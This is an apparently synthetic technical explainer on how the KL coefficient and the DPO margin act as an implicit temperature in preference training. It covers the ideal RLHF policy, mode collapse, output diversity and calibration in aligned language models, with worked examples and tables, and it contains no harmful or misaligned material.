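# The implicit temperature in preference training: how the KL coefficient and the margin affect confidence, diversity and calibration in aligned language models

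## Preference training, entropy and calibration: the concepts needed

Developers first train a large language model to continue text from the web and other sources, which yields a base model. They then adjust the base model until it answers requests in ways people like. Preference training is the part of this adjustment that uses comparisons, in which someone picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Models that have gone through it are much easier to use than base models, but they tend to give similar answers when a user asks the same open question many times, because training has moved most of the probability onto one kind of answer.

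Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, collected a hundred two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member from a preference-trained model. The doctor was repeatedly named "Dr. Amelia", and all three openings shown in their slides begin with her. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, gives the name Astrid to more than one in ten of its "random" characters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) gives Elara as the telltale name of Google's Gemma models and Elias as that of others.

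A base model's outputs vary much more. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled sixteen stories per prompt from Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish a copy after every training stage, and estimated how many distinct stories the sixteen amounted to. The estimate was 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the two fully trained versions. Yet a separate language model, acting as judge, preferred the trained versions' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

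### A model as a probability distribution

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The model builds a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

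Sampling temperature is a number that divides the scores before the softmax. Suppose that after "Dr." a model could only continue with Amelia, Emma or Omar, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. (The numbers are invented.)

| Sampling temperature | Amelia | Emma | Omar | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 1.02 |

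A low temperature increases the most likely token's lead over the others, and a high one shrinks it. The tokens' ranking stays the same. The model doesn't change either, since temperature is a setting that users choose when they generate text. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even for every token choice, including where only one continuation makes sense, so the text can become incoherent. At 1.4, the model that Slocum and colleagues used for doctor stories wrote that Dr. Amelia "felded" her sibling's hand, and the text then broke down into fragments of code.

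The last column of the table gives the entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of outcome $y$, the sum runs over all outcomes, and the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. With three outcomes, its maximum is log 3, about 1.10, when all are equally likely. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is 2.3 names at temperature 1 and 1.6 at temperature 0.5. The Olmo 3 figures use the Vendi score, which is also an effective number of options but counts two stories as partly the same when their meanings are close. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0, so their comparison probably understates how varied the base model is in normal use.

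### From base model to preference-trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the effect of the later training stages with an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a fully trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

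The first step after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning. Developers show the model example requests with good answers, and it learns to imitate the answers by next-token prediction, as in pretraining. About ten thousand examples were standard when ChatGPT appeared; Tülu 3 used around a million. The fine-tuned model then usually serves as the reference model, which stays fixed and is used to measure how far the model moves during preference training.

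Next come the preference pairs. Human raters, or nowadays often another language model, see two responses to a prompt and mark one as preferred. Most methods interpret these choices through the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The prompt is $x$, the preferred response $y^+$ and the rejected one $y^-$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for how good response $y$ is as an answer to $x$, the sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. This probability depends only on the difference in rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response wins 50% of the time, and if they differ by 1.39, the better response wins 80% of the time. The formula is the same whether the other 20% of choices were slips or came from people with different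 tastes. This matters because raters often disagree. Slocum and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 37% for HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and note that much of this is thought to be random noise.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a language model refitted to put out a single score, by choosing $r$ so that the formula gives high probability to the choices the raters made. Then the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy towards what scores well. The goal of the second step is

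$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over responses that the policy generates for the prompt $x$. KL, defined below, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point and a small one leaves it free to chase reward.

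The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that maximises its score without limit ends up exploiting its mistakes. The penalty also affects variety. Without it, as Lanchantin and colleagues point out, it is optimal to put all the probability on the top-scoring response, and even when several responses tie for the top, putting it all on one of them is still optimal. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, call the coefficient a temperature parameter, written as tau. The name fits because in the ideal solution $\beta$ divides the reward just as the sampling temperature divides the token scores.

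Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. For each pair it minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

The only new symbol is the log-ratio gap $\Delta$, which is the change in the preferred response's log-probability relative to the reference model, minus the same change for the rejected response. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so $\Delta$ is zero and the implied chance that $y^+$ wins is 50%. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, $\Delta$ rises to 1.39. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common choice, the implied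 chance is still only 53%, and minimizing the loss continues to widen the gap.

In theory, DPO and RLHF share the same ideal policy for a given $\beta$, but current practice is more complicated than either formula. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 with many more stages, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong, and a final stage that merges several specialist models into one. Some stages have no KL coefficient. The developers of Olmo 3, for example, ran RLVR without a KL penalty.

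### KL divergence and its two directions

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

It averages, over the policy's responses, how much more probable they have become than they were under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. For example, a reference model might tell two jokes equally often, while the policy tells the first 99% of the time. The divergence written above, which is called reverse KL and is the one used in the RLHF objective, is then 0.64. Swapping the two distributions, so that the average is over the reference model's responses, gives the forward KL, which is 1.61.

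If the policy drops the second joke altogether, reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while forward KL becomes infinite. Reverse KL heavily penalizes responses that are unlikely under the reference model, but only lightly penalizes dropping likely ones. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes reverse KL as more mode-seeking and forward KL as mode-covering, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. In its experiments on mathematical reasoning, reverse KL did better, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful for the task.

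An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) takes the penalty apart:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The first term on the right is the policy's entropy, so the penalty rewards variety. The second rewards responses to which the reference model assigns high probability. A single coefficient, $\beta$, sets the strength of both. The same work proves that a policy trained to the optimum under this penalty gives every response some probability, provided the reference model does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. This guarantee is weak, because even a one-in-a-million chance satisfies it, and users will almost never see a response that rare.

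### Mode collapse and calibration

Mode collapse, in the sense that matters to users, occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few kinds of response even though many good ones exist. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the example of five requests for a joke about coffee. In all five responses, the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. How much repetition counts as collapse depends on the standard of comparison. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's outputs with the target distribution they should match, and uses the term collapse when the outputs are more similar to one another than samples from the target are. By that measure, some models' outputs are too varied.

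Calibration applies to questions with right answers. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The model may state its confidence in words, or researchers may calculate it from the token probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, Slocum and colleagues take the probabilities of the letters A to D as the first token of the answer and rescale them to add up to one.

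Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses this into a single number. Researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 95% but its accuracy is 80%, so the gap is 15 points. On the other 40, its average confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points. A model can have a low ECE and still know very little. If it guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence, its ECE will be close to zero.

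### Four things "diversity" can mean

Diversity of *wording* is the easiest to measure, by counting distinct words and phrases across samples. To measure diversity of *meaning*, researchers need a model that places texts with similar content close together, so that they can compute the average distance between samples. The two can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that one of the trained Olmo 3 models scored 0.80 for diversity of wording, up from the base model's 0.23, while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

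Diversity of *solution method* matters when a user can sample several answers to a problem. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a hard geometry problem that can only be solved with coordinates. If raters mildly favour classical proofs, a sharpened model may try a classical proof every time and fail, so a hundred samples would be little more useful than one.

Diversity of *opinion* concerns whose views appear. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and the rest split among three other policies. A model that picks the higher minimum wage 99% of the time agrees with the majority but misrepresents the population. Counting distinct words would not detect this, and measuring distances between texts may miss it too, since two essays on the same subject can be close together and still reach opposite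 conclusions.

### What researchers disagree about

The main dispute is whether the sharpness comes from the training objective or from the data. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty in the objective, which in their analysis inflates majority preferences. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to raters' preference for familiar text, which would leave the policy narrower than its base even with a perfect reward model and a perfect optimiser. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that the right prompt can bring out the same convergence in a base model, before any preference training.

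Others doubt that the sharpness is a fault, since wrong answers also add to diversity. When Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among only the correct outputs, less than a tenth of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

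## How the KL coefficient sets the sharpness of the ideal policy

The RLHF objective, which trades reward against distance from the reference model, has an exact solution. This solution is the policy that training would reach with unlimited capacity and a perfect optimiser. Nobody can compute it for a real language model, because it involves a sum over every possible response, but most arguments about lost diversity start from its formula.

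### Solving for the ideal policy

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The problem is to choose a probability $\pi(y)$ for every response so as to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

while keeping the sum of the probabilities at one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, uses a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximising under a constraint. Add $\lambda\big(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\big)$ to the expression, differentiate with respect to the probability of one response, and set the result to zero:

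$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Only the reward and the log-ratio vary from one response to another. Rearranging therefore gives $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) = r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, and exponentiating both sides gives the ideal policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

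$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, every policy other than $\pi^*$ scores lower. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that maximising reward with this penalty amounts to matching a fixed target distribution, so one can ask whether that target is diverse.

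Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z$, which leaves something anyone can calculate:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

### A temperature on the reward only

In the second term, $\beta$ acts as a temperature. As $\beta$ grows, the term approaches zero and the policy approaches the reference model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. If several responses tie, the policy splits the probability among them in the same proportions as the reference model.

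The first term does not contain $\beta$. Suppose the reference model writes one correct proof fifteen times as often as another, and both earn a reward of 1. The ideal policy also writes it fifteen times as often, whether $\beta$ is 1 or 0.001. This matters for RLVR, where every correct answer usually earns the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that no setting of $\beta$ then makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

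When the rewards differ, $\beta$ determines how much extra reward is needed to offset a lower log-probability under the reference model. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a familiar response has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and a less familiar one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely under the ideal policy when $\beta$ is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. Above that value the familiar response is more likely, and below it the higher-reward one is.

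The exception is a reward that rises with the reference model's log-probability, in which case a low $\beta$ sharpens the reference model too. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, work out the extreme case, where the reward is exactly that log-probability. The ideal policy is then the reference model raised to the power $1 + 1/\beta$, which is the 11th power at $\beta = 0.1$. Preference rewards are far from this extreme, but if raters like familiar text, as Zhang and colleagues argue, a weaker version of the effect follows.

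### From a mild preference to a near-certain choice

The Bradley-Terry model supplies the reward gap. If raters prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ in a share $p$ of comparisons, the gap is $\log(p/(1-p))$, and the odds of the two responses under the ideal policy are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table gives the probability of the preferred response when these are the only two responses and the reference model finds them equally likely.

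| Raters who prefer it | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 99.9999998% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | 100%, less about 1 in 10⁶⁰ |

At $\beta = 1$ the policy reproduces the split among the raters, and a lower $\beta$ exaggerates it. *RLVF* (2024) contains a similar result for a reward equal to the log-ratio of two models' probabilities, with the second model as the reference. The ideal policy at $\beta = 1$ is then exactly the first model. By the same formula, at $\beta = 0.5$ a response that is twice as probable under the first model as under the second has its odds multiplied by four.

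Slocum and colleagues state an equivalent of the odds formula and expect even a choice between two synonyms to collapse onto one word. Whether it does depends on $\beta$ and on how strongly raters prefer one word. If raters favour one synonym 51% of the time and the reference model uses both equally often, the ideal policy uses the favoured one 60% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.01$. If raters are exactly tied, the ideal policy keeps the reference model's odds at any $\beta$.

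The figures in the table also depend heavily on the assumption that both responses are equally likely under the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, an 80% preference multiplies the odds by about a million, but differences in reference probability can outweigh this because the probability of a whole response is a product over many tokens. Two responses of 200 tokens differ by a factor of a million if the tokens of one are, on average, 7% less likely than those of the other. At $\beta = 0.01$, the tokens would have to be half as likely on average to offset the same preference, which is much rarer between two sensible answers.

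The formula also shows why DPO shares this ideal policy. Solving it for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$, and $Z$ cancels between two responses to one prompt, so the reward gap equals $\beta\Delta$. This is the quantity inside the DPO loss. The ideal log-ratio gap is therefore

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

or 13.9 for an 80% preference at $\beta = 0.1$. The terminology can confuse here. Zhao calls the $\beta$ in the DPO loss an inverse temperature, because it multiplies $\Delta$, whereas in $\pi^*$ it divides the reward. There is no conflict, since a smaller $\beta$ means that $\Delta$ must grow larger to express the same preference. All this assumes that training can learn $p$, which real datasets with one label per pair make difficult.

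### Why a stated beta means little on its own

Multiplying both the rewards and $\beta$ by ten leaves the ideal policy unchanged, because the formula depends on them only through the ratio $r/\beta$. Adding a constant to all the rewards also changes nothing. A $\beta$ of 0.1 can therefore produce a sharp policy or a flat one, depending on how large the reward gaps are.

With Bradley-Terry rewards, the raters' consistency determines the size of the gaps. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, infer individual users' preferences from their choices, and they give the raters a temperature of their own:

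$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

Doubling both the rewards and $\tau$ leaves every choice probability unchanged, so choices alone can't separate strong preferences from low noise. Shen and colleagues solve this by fixing the scale of the reward. Standard reward models fix $\tau$ at 1 instead, so noisier raters produce smaller reward gaps. Suppose careful raters pick the better of two summaries 95% of the time, and hurried raters pick it 60% of the time. The reward gaps are 2.94 and 0.41. At $\beta = 0.1$, and with equal reference odds, the ideal policy favours the better summary by six trillion to one when trained on the careful labels and by 58 to one when trained on the hurried labels.

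Training code often rescales the reward again. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation $s$. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, note that this division changes the effective temperature. They give the new coefficient as $\beta$ divided by $s$, but this appears to be a slip, because dividing the reward by $s$ has the same effect on the ideal policy as multiplying $\beta$ by $s$. With right-or-wrong rewards, $s$ is 0.5 on a prompt where half the answers are right and about 0.1 where one in a hundred is. For the same nominal $\beta$, the effective coefficient is therefore about five times smaller on the harder prompt, and it changes as the model improves. Some versions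 of GRPO omit the division.

Developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes. The target is then a better guide to the policy's sharpness than the coefficient. Others periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. If training converges before each replacement, the first round ends at $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, up to normalisation. The second round starts there and ends at $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(2r/\beta)$. After $k$ rounds the result is the ideal policy for $\beta/k$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) also describes this equivalence.

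The KL penalty applied in the code may also differ from the one in the formula. Training has to estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of doing so. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average when the model trains on its own fresh samples. Adding the same log-ratio to the loss gives a gradient that averages zero, so it adds noise but no penalty, whatever the value of $\beta$. Where this set-up trained stably on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, it performed much like a run with $\beta$ at zero.

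The usual GRPO code adds a different estimator to the loss, and Shah and colleagues show that the result is a forward KL penalty at each token. The exponential formula doesn't hold for forward KL. For a forward KL penalty on whole responses, GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum $\beta\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. If the only two possible responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 1 and 0, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the better response gets 99.995% of the probability under reverse KL and 95% under forward KL. Token-level forward KL may give a different figure, but the example shows that the direction of the penalty can change how sharp the optimum is at the same $\beta$.

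### Values used in practice

For RLHF and DPO, Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of the KL coefficient at 0.01 to 0.1, citing work from 2022 to 2024. Reasoning training often uses lower values. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common, and *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) found that 0.001 worked best on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic. Much higher values stalled learning there, and much lower ones risked policy collapse. Shah and colleagues ran RLVR with coefficients from 0.005 to 1. In their stable set-ups, the lower coefficients they compared gave better results on mathematics. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5, like those of Olmo 3, dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a rule checks the answers.

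These numbers come from systems with different reward scales, so they can't be used to rank the policies from flat to sharp. In RLVR with unnormalised rewards, though, a right answer typically scores 1 and a wrong one 0. At $\beta = 0.05$, the formula multiplies the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by $e^{20}$, about 485 million. At 0.001 the factor is $e^{1000}$, which has 435 digits. In both cases the ideal policy is almost always right on any problem that the reference model occasionally solves. The two targets are nearly identical, so if two such runs behave differently, the reason is probably the speed and stability of training.

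Setting $\beta$ to exactly zero changes the target, because the correct answers no longer have to keep their reference proportions. How probability divides among them then depends on the optimiser, the length of the run and chance in the early samples.

### The two halves of the penalty

With the KL penalty split into its entropy bonus and its pull towards the reference model (the cross-entropy term), the objective reads

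$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] \;+\; \beta\,H(\pi) \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$$

This explains why $\beta$ is a temperature on the reward alone. The first and last terms combine into one score, $r(y) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. To get the best policy for a score with an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$, we divide the score by $\beta$ and take the softmax. The division turns the reward into $r(y)/\beta$, but it turns $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ into $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, which doesn't depend on $\beta$.

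Slocum and colleagues give the entropy bonus a weight of its own, $\alpha$, and keep $\beta$ for the pull towards the reference model. The ideal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

and setting $\alpha = \beta$ brings back the standard formula. Their training method, Soft Preference Learning, builds on this separation.

Diversity is hard to control with $\beta$ when a single coefficient sets both the reward for entropy and the pull towards the reference model. Raising $\beta$ strengthens both equally, so the policy ends up no more varied than the reference model. On the way there, variety can rise and then fall. Suppose the reference model gives a stock answer 90% of the time and a fresh one 10% of the time, while 80% of raters prefer the fresh one. With a huge $\beta$, the fresh answer stays at 10%. It reaches 31%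 at $\beta = 1$ and 50% at $\beta = 0.63$, where entropy is highest. At $\beta = 0.1$, the stock answer has all but disappeared. Lowering $\beta$ therefore increases variety until it reaches 0.63, because the raters prefer the answer that the reference model rarely gives.

### Temperature on tokens and on whole responses

The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ in Slocum and colleagues' formula is a sequence-level temperature, because raising the standard ideal policy to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and renormalising gives the policy with separate weights. The sampling temperature that users set applies to one token at a time, and the two temperatures can have opposite effects.

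Suppose a model starts its response with token A 60% of the time and with token B 40% of the time. A leads to ten equally likely endings, and B to only one. The B response then has probability 0.4 and each A response has probability 0.06. A temperature of 0.5 means squaring the probabilities and renormalising. At the token level, the squares are 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B, so B's probability falls to 31%. At the sequence level, the squares are 0.0036 for each of the ten A responses, or 0.036 in total, and 0.16 for the B response, so B's probability rises to 82%.

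Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two procedures are the same. Token-level scaling first adds up the probabilities of all the endings that follow a token and then takes the power. Sequence-level scaling takes the power of each complete response and then adds, which favours tokens that lead to a few very likely endings over tokens that lead to many unlikely ones. Tomihari and Sato give the exact size of the difference. For a power $s$ (here 2), moving from token-level to sequence-level scaling multiplies the odds of A over B by

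$$\exp\big((1-s)\,(H_s(A) - H_s(B))\big)$$

where $H_s$ is the Rényi entropy of the endings after each token, a relative of ordinary entropy that equals $\log n$ for $n$ equally likely endings. In the example the factor is 1/10, and the odds of A fall from 2.25 to 0.225.

*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) had already called token-level scaling myopic. Token-level scaling can change which response is most likely, whereas sequence-level scaling, as Slocum and colleagues note, always keeps the ranking. At a token-level temperature of 0.1, the first token in the example is A 98% of the time. Each A response then has a probability of nearly 10%, and the B response, originally by far the most likely, has less than 2%.

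Lowering the temperature of each token separately can also increase the entropy of the whole sequence. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows this with a sequence of two tokens. The first token takes one value with probability 51%, and the second is then close to 50/50. Otherwise, the second is 99% certain. The sequence's entropy falls from 1.074 at temperature 1 to 1.058 at one third, then rises to 1.077 at 0.1, because the first token more often takes the value that leaves the second uncertain. Lowering the temperature of the whole sequence's distribution never raises entropy, but it takes a lot of computation, since the right probability for each token depends on everything that could follow it.

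Neither kind of temperature simply reverses the effect of a low $\beta$. Applying a sequence-level temperature $T$ to the ideal policy gives $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1/T}\exp(r(y)/(\beta T))$, up to normalisation. Reducing the reward's influence from its level at $\beta = 0.1$ to its level at $\beta = 1$ requires $T = 10$, which also takes the tenth root of the reference model's probabilities. If a fluent response was a billion times as likely as a garbled one under the reference model, that ratio would shrink to about eight, and there are far more garbled responses than fluent ones.

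## What beta and the margin do when DPO is trained on real data

The ideal log-ratio gap between two responses is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer the first. A DPO dataset usually contains a single preference label per pair rather than $p$, and DPO treats that label as if every rater had preferred the chosen response.

### One label per pair

For a single verdict, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, which falls as the gap $\Delta$ rises. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.69 for a gap of 0, 0.31 for a gap of 10 and 0.007 for a gap of 50. It never reaches a minimum for any positive $\beta$.

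*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that if one response always beats another, the reward gap between them is infinite, and the ideal policy gives the loser zero probability however large the KL coefficient is. A response can win every comparison in the dataset even when people disagree about it. If 80% of people prefer a response and the dataset holds three independent votes on it, all three will favour it 51% of the time, and the data used to train DPO will then contain no sign of the other 20%.

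In one experiment, DPO trained a policy over just three responses, where the first beat the second and third, and the second beat the third. After 18,000 training steps, the policy had put all the probability on the first response at every value of $\beta$ tested. A language model can't adjust each response separately, and it sees each pair only a few times, so the gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses stays finite. But the gap often stops growing because training ends, and $\beta$ then affects its final size only indirectly.

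According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF is less exposed to the problem because developers regularise the reward model and it underfits the labels. Its reward gaps stay finite, so the KL penalty can still counterbalance them. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) builds regularisation into the reward model's loss, using a prior that treats every preference probability as equally plausible. With a weight of 1 on the pull towards that prior, one label moves the best estimate to 67%, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would keep pushing it towards 100%.

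DPO does have a finite optimum when labels on the same pair, or on pairs that the model can't tell apart, disagree. Suppose they split 90/10. The average loss is

$$-0.9\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - 0.1\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

and it is lowest at the ideal gap for $p = 0.9$, which is $\log(9)/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this is about 22 nats (the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural), which multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 3.5 billion. At $\beta = 0.01$ it is 220 nats. Disagreement among raters therefore makes the target finite, but at the usual values of $\beta$ the target is still very far away.

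Even with a gap of 22, the rejected response can remain more likely than the chosen one if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only under an implicit assumption, and that when it fails, DPO optimises the advantage over the reference model.

### Two jobs for one coefficient

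Since real training usually stops before it reaches any optimum, the speed of learning matters. The size of the DPO loss's gradient with respect to the gap is

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta}\right| = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

At the start of training, $\Delta$ is zero and the gradient is $\beta/2$. The gradient falls to half that value when $\beta\Delta = \log 3$, which is a gap of 11 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 110 at $\beta = 0.01$. Cutting $\beta$ tenfold therefore makes the first steps ten times smaller, but it also lets the gap grow ten times wider before learning slows to the same degree. In a run of fixed length at a fixed learning rate, the smaller steps limit how far the policy moves, while the later slowdown lets it move further.

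For a single pair, raising $\beta$ strengthens the push while $\beta\Delta$ is below about 1.28, which corresponds to an implied preference of 78%, and weakens it above that point. This helps explain why several of the papers discussed below call a larger $\beta$ more aggressive, although in theory it keeps the policy closer to the reference model. A larger $\beta$ is more aggressive early in training with a simple optimiser.

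Kruzhilov (2026) measured both effects in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, an August 2026 preprint. The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset. It used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose step is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate. The first gradients were proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. The table shows how far each policy had moved when it best separated preferred from rejected responses on held-out pairs. The last column is the product of the first and third.

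| $\beta$ | KL divergence per token | Mean gap $\Delta$ | $\beta\Delta$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.008 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 (one run) | 0.01 | 12 | 3.7 |

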